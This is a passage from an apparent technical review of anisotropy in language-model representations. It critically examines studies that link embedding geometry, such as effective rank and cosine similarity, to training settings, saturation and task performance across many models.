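The finding shows that anisotropy is not "inherent" in the strongest sense, because not every transformer must end up anisotropic. MiT, one of Godey and colleagues' own examples, shows the same thing. The finding does not show what happens before the last normalisation step. An earlier layer can be strongly anisotropic even when the model's final representations are not, which may be why the Pythia model mentioned earlier had an average cosine of about 0.8.

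### Across layers and over training

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measures anisotropy at each layer as the share of variance along the strongest direction after centring. In decoders (left-to-right models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2), this share is low in the first and last layers and high in the middle. It varies less across layers in encoders such as BERT, which read in both directions. Ethayarajh had instead found that GPT-2's average cosine was highest in the last layer, but average cosine is affected by the mean, which centring removes.

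Massive activations could produce much of the peak in the middle layers, where they are usually largest. If one coordinate equals 1,000 at one position in 500 and 0 elsewhere, and 4,000 other coordinates each have a variance of 0.25, that one coordinate accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Yet at 499 of every 500 positions, the variance is spread evenly across the 4,000 other coordinates. A high peak therefore may not reflect typical hidden representations.

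Razzhigaev and colleagues also examined checkpoints saved during training. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, anisotropy grew and then levelled off. In models including four sizes of Bloom, intrinsic dimension averaged over layers rose sharply early in training and later declined. They interpret this as an initial expansion followed by compression into more compact concepts. The models kept improving during the decline, so a later checkpoint can perform better than an earlier one even though its representations have lower intrinsic dimension.

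### Syntax, curvature and early gradients

The most recent theory focuses on common words rather than rare ones. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose that syntax favours a simple, low-dimensional arrangement of representations, and that training then amplifies this arrangement. They assume that representations with related meanings lie near a smooth curved surface. Such a surface is nearly flat around any point, so small movements along it stay almost entirely within the flat (tangent) directions. On a circle of radius 1, for example, moving 0.1 along the circle takes a point about 0.1 along the tangent but only 0.005 away from it.

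This affects learning because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of its inputs and the error signals at its outputs. If the inputs vary by $t$ along the tangent directions, they vary by about $t^2$ in the directions of curvature, and the gradients scale the same way. For small $t$, the weights therefore adapt mainly to the tangent directions. Later layers then respond more to those directions, which strengthens the gradients along them. Bernas and colleagues suggest that anisotropy forms this way early in training and persists because later updates are small.

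The theory holds only if common words stay close to a central position. Bernas and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each type's embedding moved from its own average across checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance was smaller for more common types, with a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was −0.2 and +0.1. They attribute the difference to EuroBERT's training objective and balanced mix of languages. Adam could explain the −0.5 more simply, since it gives rare types a higher effective learning rate and so makes their embeddings move further.

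They tested the main claim on ten models. For each layer, they approximated the tangent directions by the few directions along which inputs varied most early in training. They then compared the gradients along these directions with the gradients along the same number of perpendicular directions. In early training of the larger EuroBERT, the squared gradient per direction was 11 to 69 times as large along the chosen directions as along the perpendicular ones. Removing the chosen directions raised the IsoScore* of the gradients by 1% to 24%, while removing the perpendicular ones changed it by about 0.2% at most. The effects were generally weaker late in training, and in a few cases removing the chosen directions slightly lowered the score.

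These tests are easier to pass than they appear. The inputs are a factor in the gradient, so gradients will tend to be large wherever the inputs vary most, whether or not the representations lie on a curved surface. The comparison directions match the chosen ones in number but not in variance, and a control with equal variance would test the theory much better. The formal argument also relies on smoothness and on common words staying near their centres, and it uses nothing specific to syntax.

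### Compatible and conflicting explanations

Word frequency and Adam are parts of one explanation of why the embedding table shifts. Frequency determines which way rare words move, and Adam prevents common words from balancing them. Self-attention can act alongside them because it affects hidden representations, including in models that don't process words. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not measure hidden representations, so it is unclear how much of the anisotropy there Coupled Adam would remove. The tangent argument is compatible with both mechanisms because it concerns the inputs to any weight matrix.

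The explanations conflict when one is treated as sufficient. Frequency alone cannot shift the embedding table's mean under plain gradient descent or explain the anisotropy of the speech models. If the large Pythia models and MiT avoid anisotropy, then attention alone does not make it unavoidable. Bernas and colleagues also disagree with the earlier work about whether the process starts with the stable vectors of common words or the drift of rare ones.

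Kulkarni and colleagues found that larger batches consistently raise effective rank but don't guarantee better performance. They also found that lower weight decay reduces effective rank, with inconsistent effects on performance.

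## A controlled comparison of 108 language models

Released models usually differ in size, data and training settings, so any link between their geometry and their quality is hard to interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training 108 small models and varying the settings systematically. They conclude that no geometric measure reliably predicts performance, although their results contain some evidence of a link, especially among the larger models.

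### The models and the vectors

The models follow the design of OLMo, a family of openly released language models. Each has six layers, vectors of 64 to 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,304 types. They were trained on the Pile, the English collection also used to train the Pythia models. Kulkarni and colleagues give the sizes as 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, but this count must include the unembedding matrix, because the six layers of the smallest model together have about 0.25 million weights, while its unembedding matrix has 3.2 million.

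The standard model was trained on 8 billion tokens in batches of 32 sequences, where a batch is the text processed between two weight updates. Its weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update, was 0.1. A published rule set the learning rate for each model size, and the rate fell to 1% of its peak by the end of training. Each of the other models differs from the standard in one row of the table.

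| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, 1 and 10 times the standard |
| Final learning rate | 0, 1% and 10% of the peak |
| Training tokens, with batch size | 8 billion (32), 32 billion (64), 64 billion (128), 128 billion (512) |

The five rows list 18 variants for each of six sizes, or 108 in total. But the standard model appears in every row, so there are only 14 different settings per size, or 84 in all.

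Kulkarni and colleagues measured the rows of the unembedding matrix and the final-layer representations of each input text's last token. They computed effective rank (as a percentage of its maximum) and average cosine on both sets of vectors, and the partition score only on the rows. Neither average cosine is exactly inter-type cosine similarity, because the rows are weights rather than hidden representations, and two texts can end in the same token type.

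### Loss on familiar text

On a sample of the Pile, models with a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models, those with a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80%, and among the smallest models, those with a loss of about 6.5 had effective ranks from 10% to 80%. The worst models were not the ones with the lowest rank, and many models with a high rank did poorly.

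The next table gives Spearman correlations with the loss, which compare how two quantities rank the models. A negative value means a higher score goes with a lower loss. The second column removes the effect of model size and training tokens with a linear regression, and the third controls for all the training settings. The last column shows how much more of the variance in loss the measure explains beyond size, computation and tokens, in models held out from the fit.

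| Measure | Unadjusted | Size and tokens removed | All settings controlled | Added variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, rows | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.3% |
| Average cosine, rows | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.17 | 0.1% |
| Partition score, rows | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.28 | 2.9% |
| Effective rank, final layer | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.9% |
| Average cosine, final layer | 0.39 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.1% |

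The final-layer results show why the adjustments are necessary. Effective rank in the final layer has the strongest unadjusted correlation with loss of any measure, but higher rank goes with higher loss, the opposite of what would be expected if isotropy improved performance. Model size accounts for most of this correlation, and none remains after controlling for size and tokens. Final-layer cosine, the measure here closest to the one people have used to judge models, also has almost no relationship with loss after controlling for all settings.

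Kulkarni and colleagues also adjusted for size and tokens with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from both. The correlation for the rows' effective rank was still −0.72, and they infer that the measure captures something beyond size and data. I doubt it, because the correlation for the final-layer effective rank was also still 0.73 after the same adjustment. The fitted law probably didn't remove the effect of size.

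The better evidence for effective rank comes from comparing models of the same size. Within each of the six sizes, the unadjusted correlation between effective rank and loss was between −0.61 and −0.71. If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of −0.65 would mean that the model with the higher rank has the lower loss in about 73% of pairs. That is well above chance, but loss is a better basis for choosing a model and is just as easy to measure.

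### A shared mean in the unembedding matrix

Models with low effective rank tend to have high cosine similarity between rows, although some high-rank models do too. A shared mean probably explains most of this pattern. The smallest model has an average cosine of 0.91. If its rows all had the same length, shared a mean large enough to produce that cosine, and otherwise varied evenly in all directions, one direction would hold 91% of the sum of squared singular values and the other 63 would share 9%. The effective rank would then be 35 out of 64, or 55%, compared with the measured 49%. The same calculation comes close for two larger models.

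| Model | Average cosine of rows | Measured effective rank | Effective rank from a shared mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.91 | 49% | 55% |
| 28 million | 0.79 | 74% | 79% |
| 75 million | 0.66 | 85% | 88% |

The softmax cancels any vector that all rows of the unembedding matrix share. Kulkarni and colleagues did not centre the matrix, so a component that has no effect on the predictions may account for much of the variation in both measures. The analysis is worth repeating with centred rows.

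The partition score was close to 0.5 for most models, whatever their loss. It dropped sharply only with the weakest weight decay, which lets the rows grow longer.

### New text, fine-tuning and compression

Kulkarni and colleagues then tested whether geometry predicts what happens after ordinary pretraining. They measured the loss on program code from a different collection. They also fine-tuned the models (continued their training) on Python code or mathematical web pages, then measured the loss on the new material, and again on the Pile to see how much the models had forgotten. Finally, they quantised the original models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

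The table shows the correlation of each loss with the geometry of the unembedding matrix before and after removing size and tokens.

| Loss measured on | Effective rank, unadjusted | Effective rank, adjusted | Cosine, unadjusted | Cosine, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from a new collection | −0.67 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Python, after fine-tuning on it | −0.63 | 0.04 | 0.51 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | 0.01 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
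| The Pile, after fine-tuning on Python | −0.59 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| The Pile, after fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.63 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| The Pile, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.23 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| New code, after quantisation | −0.66 | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Loss on the Pile predicted loss on the new code much better than any geometric measure did, and the relationship between the two losses was almost linear. Performance after fine-tuning was harder to predict. The best fine-tuned models often had a high effective rank, but many others with an equal or higher rank did much worse. Loss on the Pile was not a reliable predictor either.

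Forgetting hardly depended on geometry. After fine-tuning, models of very different rank had similar losses on the Pile. Models with weak weight decay, whose unembedding matrices had the lowest effective ranks, tended to do best. In the final layer, with all settings controlled, a higher cosine went with higher loss on the Pile after fine-tuning on Python (0.27) and lower loss after fine-tuning on mathematics (−0.27). Both correlations are statistically significant despite their opposite signs, so a single significant correlation here is weak evidence.

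Effective rank looks most promising as a predictor of loss after quantisation. In the smallest models, this loss rose almost steadily as the rank fell, and the 28-million-parameter models followed the same pattern with a few exceptions. The pattern was inconsistent in the 75-million-parameter models. Some of the smallest models with a very low rank had a good loss before quantisation but a very poor loss afterwards.

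However, these models had weak weight decay, which also lets weights grow large. Large, uneven weights can be harder to store in a few bits, so weight size could explain the damage as well as low rank could.

### Training settings as confounders

A confounder affects two quantities and so makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Batch size is one example. As batches grew, effective rank rose, though only slightly in the larger models, while the loss first fell and then rose again. Beyond the best batch size, a higher rank therefore went with a worse model.

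Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches the frequent tokens dominate the updates and push the rows in similar directions. The number of updates may also matter. All these models were trained on 8 billion tokens, so raising the batch size from 32 to 512 cut the number of updates from about 122,000 to 7,600. A random matrix of this shape has nearly the maximum effective rank, and a model trained with fewer updates may have kept more of its initial randomness.

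Stronger weight decay raised the effective rank and lowered the cosine between rows at every model size. But the 4- and 8-million-parameter models had the lowest loss with weak decay, while larger models did better with somewhat stronger decay. The same change in geometry therefore accompanied worse performance in some models and better performance in others.

The learning rate strongly affected loss but had little effect on rank. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, rather than near zero, gave a higher rank and a lower cosine similarity between the rows, but also a higher loss.

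Only training on more tokens improved both the loss and the geometry. But the batch size rose from 32 to 512 along with the number of tokens, and larger batches raise effective rank by themselves, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The change in batch size may also explain why the partition score rose with more data here, while Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that it fell.

When only the batch size changed, the partition score tracked the loss well and was highest where the loss was lowest. It did not track the loss when the learning rate or weight decay changed. A researcher who varied only the batch size could have concluded that the partition score predicts performance.

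There is a limit to what the controlled correlations can show. The settings largely determine the geometry, and there were no repeated runs with the same settings and different random seeds. Controlling for the settings therefore removes most of the variation in rank, including any part that might affect the loss. The weak correlations show that effective rank tells someone who already knows the settings little more about the loss. They don't prove that it has no effect. (They are also imprecise: for effective rank, the paper gives −0.13 in one place and −0.26 in another.)

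### Models that get worse late in training

The strongest earlier argument that low rank is harmful came from small models that deteriorate towards the end of training, which researchers call saturation. In *Pythia*'s evaluations, the 160-million-parameter model correctly predicted the last word of 36.8% of passages in the LAMBADA benchmark after 93,000 training steps, but only 32.8% at the end of training, after 143,000. The 410-million-parameter model improved slightly over the same period. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten runs at each of five model sizes, using a different random seed for each run. Performance dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million, so the decline was not due to chance in a single run.

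Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, linked this decline to geometry. They found that loss on the Pile rose late in training in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. In the smallest models, the average cosine similarity between final-layer representations jumped at about the same time. The singular values of the unembedding matrix gradually became more equal, and then the largest abruptly came to dominate.

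Their explanation is the softmax bottleneck. A model with $d$-dimensional representations computes about 50,000 scores from $d$ numbers, so the matrix of scores over all contexts has rank at most $d$. If the true probabilities need a higher rank, no choice of weights can match them exactly. To find the rank at which this limit begins to affect predictions, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models and fitted new unembedding matrices of limited rank. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. The Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters are below this threshold, with 512 and 768 dimensions.

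This is good evidence that a narrow output layer limits performance. It explains the decline less convincingly, because the limit is the same throughout training. A model that reaches its limit should stop improving, but it could in principle keep the weights it already has. Godey and colleagues note that they could follow training only in Pythia, and that their results don't imply that all small models must saturate.

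Kulkarni and colleagues tested the connection by training OLMo-14M, a copy of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model with one architectural difference. In each layer of OLMo-14M, as in most transformers, a small network receives the output of attention. In Pythia, attention and this network run in parallel on the same input. Pythia's developers used the parallel version at every size for consistency, although it is generally not recommended below 6 billion parameters.

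| Model | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Drops sharply | Rises |
| OLMo-14M, trained like Pythia-14M | Does not collapse | Does not rise |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batch size 32 | Falls gradually to a much lower level than in the other OLMo run | Does not rise |

The second row shows that a small model can train for a very long time without getting worse. The third shows that low effective rank is not enough to cause a decline. Kulkarni and colleagues go further and call low rank "neither necessary nor sufficient" for saturation, but the experiment doesn't show that low rank is unnecessary, because none of the three models gets worse while its rank stays high.

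The low-rank run is also a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the model may not have seen enough text to saturate. It made a similar number of updates to Pythia, but its training ended after 8 billion tokens. In the repeated Pythia runs, the decline begins at step 10,000, after about 21 billion tokens. Each OLMo result also seems to come from a single run, and van der Wal and colleagues found that two of their ten 410-million-parameter runs behaved very differently from the rest.

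The cause of the decline is unclear. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect parallel attention, and they also found that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's unembedding matrix was much higher than in their own models. Collapse may be harmful only when it is abrupt.

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024), another study of Pythia, is sometimes cited as evidence against low rank, but it concerns different matrices, the attention weights. It found that layers whose weights had a higher effective rank tended to settle earlier in training, and it describes this relationship as purely correlational.

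Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, later developed the bottleneck argument without relying on Pythia. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with identical layers but capped the rank of the unembedding matrix at values from 32 to 4,096. Loss and task scores both improved with each increase in the cap. The model with a cap of 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with a cap of 32 reached after 11 billion.

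They argue that the unembedding matrix also compresses the error signal as it returns to the other layers, removing 95% to 99% of its norm. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, tested this in smaller models by reducing only the rank of the returning signal. The loss went up, but Murugan notes that this doesn't prove the normal compression is harmful.

The rank-cap experiment shows that rank can affect performance, but not that effective rank predicts which of two ordinary models is better. A cap is different from a low effective rank. A matrix capped at rank 32 has exactly 32 usable directions, whereas a matrix with 4,096 columns and an effective rank of 50% can still use all 4,096, only unequally.

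### From small models to large ones

The largest model in the comparison has 75 million parameters, and Kulkarni and colleagues say they don't know whether the findings hold for much larger ones. The smallest models are also very poor at prediction. The 4-million-parameter model typically has a loss of 6.68, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 800. This means it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 800 equally likely ones. The largest model has a perplexity of about 100.

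Effective rank may matter more in larger models. With all settings controlled, its correlation with loss was close to zero at 4 and 8 million parameters, about −0.25 at 16 to 40 million, and −0.48 at 75 million. Only the last is statistically significant, and each value comes from just 18 models with four or five control variables. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the batches were too large more often for the small models, which would weaken the correlation there. If the trend is real, the study may underestimate how useful the measure is at realistic model sizes.

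Extreme collapse may be rare in larger models, however. *Bolmo* (2025) reports substantial high-rank structure in the input and output tables of several released models, with one exception. Late deterioration isn't inevitable either. *EvoLM* (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on up to 320 billion tokens and found that longer pretraining continued to improve general performance, with diminishing returns.

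Almost all the models were trained on one data set, the Pile. In a small side comparison, two models trained on web text had nearly the same effective rank as their Pile-trained counterparts, although their reported loss was about 1.6 higher. Other choices also changed loss and geometry independently. For example, sharing one table between input and output lowered the average cosine of the 75-million-parameter model's rows from 0.66 to 0.56 but improved its loss only from 4.62 to 4.59.

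Every outcome in the study is a loss, which is the more important restriction for the question of downstream performance. Loss on new code or after fine-tuning is closer to practical use than training loss, but it doesn't measure whether a model answers questions correctly.

In *DataDecide*, from which Kulkarni and colleagues adapted their model configurations, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did use such tasks. They trained models on 25 data sets and scored them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For any two data sets, the one that ranked higher at 150 million parameters was also the better one at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Small experiments can therefore be informative about larger models, but the accuracy of these predictions varied greatly between benchmarks, and some benchmarks were hard to predict at any size. The 108-model study includes no comparable test of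 effective rank or cosine similarity.

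## Comparisons across released models, languages and data

Released models have scores on real tasks, which the 108 small models lack, but comparisons between them don't control for size, data and training settings as the study of the small models did. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by comparing one model's representations across data sets or languages, although the data may then differ in difficulty.

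### Forecasting time series

Shelim and colleagues make the strongest positive claim, which is about time series. They applied five released forecasting models, without further training, to 12 real and 10 synthetic data sets. They then measured the adjusted inter-type cosine similarity (the average inside centred clusters) in the last layer. They conclude that values near 0 reliably indicate low forecasting error.

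Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that the softmax cancels any number added to every score. A downstream task might use the scores directly, however, through a function such as

$$f = \sum_i a_i \max(z_i - b_i,\, 0),$$

where $z_i$ is the score of type $i$, $a_i$ is a weight and $b_i$ is a threshold. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and thresholds of 0.5, the three maxima are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A model with scores of −8, −9 and −10 makes exactly the same predictions, but all three maxima are 0 and the task gets no information. Shelim and colleagues prove that such a model always exists if the true scores are bounded. Isotropy is supposed to prevent this by keeping the normaliser nearly constant, so that the scores cannot shift freely.

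I don't think this argument explains their results. To match the theory, they trained a small two-layer model that divides the range of values into 512 intervals and predicts a probability for each. Its forecast is the average of the interval values, weighted by those probabilities. Shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the probabilities, so it can't change the forecast or the error. The adjusted measure also subtracts each cluster's mean, although a shared mean is one of the main reasons a normaliser varies.

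On a linear series, the small model had a cosine of 0.0000023 and an error of 0.0000096. On a series of white noise, the cosine was 0.12 and the error 0.038. The error would be higher on the noise whatever the geometry of the model's representations. A straight line is trivial to continue, but past values of white noise contain no information about the next one, so the best possible forecast is the mean.

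The table gives results for Chronos-T5, one of the released models. The context length is how many past values the model sees.

| Series | Condition | Adjusted cosine (absolute value) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal 1 | Context of 500 | 0.00076 | 0.0000066 |
| Seasonal 1 | Context of 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0793 |
| Seasonal 2 | Standard | 0.0047 | 0.00012 |
| Linear 2 | Context of 500 | 0.2474 | 0.000025 |
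| Linear 2 | Context of 100 | 0.0644 | 0.000009 |
| Trend 2 | No added noise | 0.00022 | 0.000024 |
| Trend 2 | Added noise | 0.0040 | 0.0012 |

Whenever the same series appears twice, the lower cosine goes with the lower error, as Shelim and colleagues predict. This doesn't hold across series. The linear series with a cosine of 0.2474 has an error about 3,000 times smaller than the seasonal series with a cosine of 0.0011. Over all seven rows the rank correlation is only about 0.1. (These are examples from the text of the paper, which gives no correlation coefficient for the full results.)

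The last two rows are close to a direct test of whether the difficulty of the data drives both isotropy and error, because the model's weights stayed the same and only the data changed. Shelim and colleagues write that the loss of isotropy increased the error, but adding unpredictable noise raises the error by itself, so the simpler explanation is that the noise both reduced isotropy and increased the error.

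Some of the differences near zero may also mean very little. The first value in the table is the absolute value of −0.00076. Centring alone produces that average for a cluster of about 1,300 vectors of equal length, by the formula given earlier.

Difficulty can't explain everything, though. On the two trend series, PatchTST and Moirai had a lower error on the first, while the other three models had a lower error on the second, so the series have no single order of difficulty. With Lag-Llama, shortening the context from 144 to 96 values moved the cosine away from 0 and increased the error on electricity and transport data. On rainfall and exchange rates, the same change moved the cosine towards 0 and reduced the error. Comparing cosines might therefore help someone choose a context length for a given model and series without knowing the true future values. To establish that, we would need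 to know how often this method picks the better length, not just that it sometimes does.

Shelim and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that good forecasts require overall isotropy. In every layer of Chronos-Bolt, one direction out of 512 holds at least 80% of the variance. They were surprised that the models perform well despite this, so they looked inside clusters.

### Languages with little training data

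The equivalent comparison for text keeps the model fixed and changes the language. Meyer and Buys ran translations of the same sentences in 30 languages through nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured average cosine and IsoScore in each layer and correlated them with the amount of web text available in each language. This is a proxy for the amount of training data in each language, because the models' training data are not public.

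In the last layer of every model, languages with less text tended to have higher cosines and lower IsoScores. The rank correlation between amount of text and cosine was −0.88 to −0.95 in the Llama models, −0.58 to −0.74 in Qwen and −0.25 to −0.42 in Gemma. The correlation with IsoScore ranged from +0.25 to +0.88. With 30 languages, a correlation of 0.25 could easily be due to chance, but the Llama results could not. The correlations were less consistent in earlier layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the correlation with cosine was +0.80 a quarter of the way through the model and −0.75 halfway through.

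This is good evidence that the amount of training data affects geometry, but Meyer and Buys do not correlate geometry with task scores. They would probably find a correlation, since models are generally worse at languages with little data, but we would learn little from it because a lack of data could cause both the high cosine and the low score.

Part of the difference in cosine may come from how the tokenizer splits words. A tokenizer built mostly on English tends to cut other languages into short pieces, some of which recur very often. Meyer and Buys sampled random pairs of tokens, so text made of fewer distinct pieces would yield more pairs in which both tokens are of the same type, and these pairs tend to have high cosines. Writing systems may also matter, because Amharic was the only language in the set with its own script, and its geometry did not follow its amount of data.

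Meyer and Buys cite earlier work that found Gemma 3 the strongest of the three model families across languages, but Gemma has high cosines in most layers, followed by a steep drop in the last one. A ranking by average cosine would therefore depend on the layer measured.

One version of their continued training on African languages had no penalty on geometry, and they tested it on inference, knowledge and mathematics questions. During this training, the cosine fell most in Qwen3 1.7B, by 0.105, and the model's average score fell by 0.3 points. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosine rose by 0.054 and the score rose by 3.3 points, the largest gain. Across all nine models, I calculate a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two changes, so models whose representations became less isotropic tended to improve more.

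I wouldn't conclude that anisotropy helps, since larger models also gained more. Most of the scores are also barely above guessing. Random answers would average about 19 points, and eight of the nine models started between 20 and 25. Only three models gained more than half a point, and their cosines changed by −0.020, +0.020 and +0.054.

### Four Turkish encoders

In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) compared their Turkish encoder with three others. They averaged the token vectors in each of 400 sentences and computed the average cosine between random sentences. As explained earlier, averaging tokens raises the cosine, but it should do so for all four models. The table also shows each model's results on two collections of tasks, TrGLUE and TabiBench, after further training for those tasks.

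| Model | Average cosine | Variance in strongest direction | TrGLUE | TabiBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 0.785 | 6.3% | 79.87 | 75.96 |
| ModernBERT-TR | 0.923 | 9.2% | 77.64 | 77.92 |
| TabiBERT | 0.941 | 6.8% | 77.83 | 77.58 |
| MoganBert-TR | 0.984 | 8.2% | 78.41 | 77.73 |

BERTurk has by far the lowest cosine, and it comes first on TrGLUE and last on TabiBench. A reader could conclude that isotropy helps or hurts, depending on which benchmark they looked at. The other three models are effectively tied on TabiBench, and on TrGLUE their scores rise with the cosine.

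BERTurk was trained partly to predict whether one sentence follows another, and the three newer models were not. Yılmaz and colleagues attribute BERTurk's lead on TrGLUE to this objective and suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that it also lowered the cosine. If they are right, BERTurk is a good example of confounding, because the same training choice lowered its cosine and raised its TrGLUE score. BERTurk's low total on TabiBench comes mainly from question answering and code retrieval, and performance on code, at least, depends heavily on what was in the training text.

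A second comparison in the same paper removes most of these differences. Yılmaz and colleagues trained two versions of their architecture on the same data for 10,000 steps. One predicted masked words throughout, while the other predicted the next token for the first quarter of training and then switched to masked words.

| | Masked words only | Next token first |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.973 | 0.960 |
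| Variance in strongest direction | 28.1% | 11.9% |
| Average accuracy of linear classifiers | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| Searches with a correct passage in the top ten | 9.9% | 26.3% |

The linear classifiers, trained on frozen representations, did about equally well with both versions. In the search test, which ranked passages by cosine, the second version did nearly three times as well as the first. Yılmaz and colleagues attribute the difference to the dominant direction, which a classifier can learn to ignore. Each version had only one training run, but the gap in search results is too large for that to matter much. The average cosine hardly differs between the two versions, so it would have been a poor predictor of the gap. The share of variance in the dominant direction differs much more clearly.

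### Nearly parallel vectors

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) used Mamba-130M to test whether a classifier still works when the average cosine is near its upper limit. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that updates a fixed-size state after every token instead of using attention. They froze the model, extracted one vector per sentence in several ways, and trained a small neural network to classify the vectors. They included the transformer RoBERTa for reference.

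The task in SST-2 is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with about equal numbers of each. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the score is a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The cosines are averages over sentence pairs from STS-B.

| Sentence vector | Average cosine | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, raw state after the last token | 0.9992 | 79.0% | 0.000 |
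| Mamba, output at the end of each 32-token stretch | 0.9999 | 80.5% | 0.246 |
| Mamba, average of all outputs | 0.9966 | 84.4% | 0.253 |
| RoBERTa, special first token | 0.9985 | 82.8% | 0.265 |
| RoBERTa, average of all tokens | 0.9839 | 87.7% | 0.475 |

The network classified every CoLA sentence as grammatical in all three runs when it was given the raw state. Wagh and Singh attribute this to anisotropy. The raw states in a separate sample of 1,000 pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, and they argue that a network given nearly identical inputs can only learn to give the more common answer.

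The rest of the table contradicts this explanation. A constant input would give about 50% on SST-2, but the same raw states gave 79%. The outputs in the second row also have a cosine of 0.9999, and the network learned something from them on CoLA. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are still 0.014 apart, and a classifier with large enough weights can use such a difference. The raw state may contain little easily extracted information about grammar, or the small differences may have made training too slow. Standardising each coordinate before training would help distinguish these possibilities.

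The table gives some support to isotropy as a predictor, because on both tasks the ranking by cosine is close to the ranking by score. But it has only five rows from two models, and the SST-2 results come from single runs. The extraction method probably also affects both cosine and score. RoBERTa's first token is the same special symbol in every sentence, and the last token before a break is often a full stop, so the vectors for these tokens have a lot in common. They may also carry less information than an average over the whole sentence.

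The cosine is not very stable, even for a single model and method. Mamba's averaged outputs have a cosine of 0.9966 in the table, but only 0.453 over ten sentences on unrelated topics. The paired sentences in STS-B are often close in meaning, which explains some of the difference, but I doubt it explains all of it.

### Embedding tables of six open models

Shravan's comparison of input embedding tables covers models from 135 million to 671 billion parameters. It finds that GPT-OSS-120B is about sixty times as anisotropic as the next model, but this leaves out SmolLM2-135M, which would reduce the factor to ten. The factor is also based on the length of the mean vector, which depends on how long the individual vectors are. The last column shows the approximate length of a row, calculated by dividing the length of the mean by the square root of the average cosine, assuming that the rows of an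 embedding table have similar lengths.

| Model | Length of mean vector | Average cosine | Approximate row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B is not an outlier in average cosine. Its rows do seem to be about a hundred times as long as Llama's, but a model can compensate for that by rescaling the vectors in its first layer.

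Shravan tentatively suggests that weight tying contributed to the large mean, and lists GPT-OSS-120B as a model with tied weights, but that listing seems to be a mistake. An embedding table with 201,088 types and 2,880 numbers per type has 579 million parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts 1.16 billion for the embedding and unembedding together, which matches two separate tables of that size.

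Shravan did not compare these figures with task results. The average cosine falls as the models get larger, with only small exceptions. Ranking the models by it would therefore probably order them roughly by ability, but ranking them by number of parameters would do the same without measuring geometry.

### Rankings within and between families

To be useful, a measure has to predict performance better than model size does, and it has to work among similar models. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores, computed from the covariance matrix of each model's hidden representations, with average results on factual, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tasks. It covered 18 models from the OPT, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. One score was the spectral entropy, $-\sum_d \lambda_d \log\lambda_d$, where $\lambda_d$ is the variance along principal direction $d$.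 For normalised vectors, it is higher when variance is spread over more directions. Its rank correlation was 0.917 with task results but only 0.430 with model size.

A second score in the paper conflicts with this apparently strong evidence for isotropy. It divides the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance by a measure of how compressed the representations are, so a higher value means more anisotropy relative to compression. Its correlation with task results was +0.926. The two results can both be true, since variance can be spread over more directions overall while the largest and smallest variances move further apart. So "more isotropic models are better" is not an accurate summary, and neither is Zang and colleagues' own view that anisotropy directly impairs a model's abilities.

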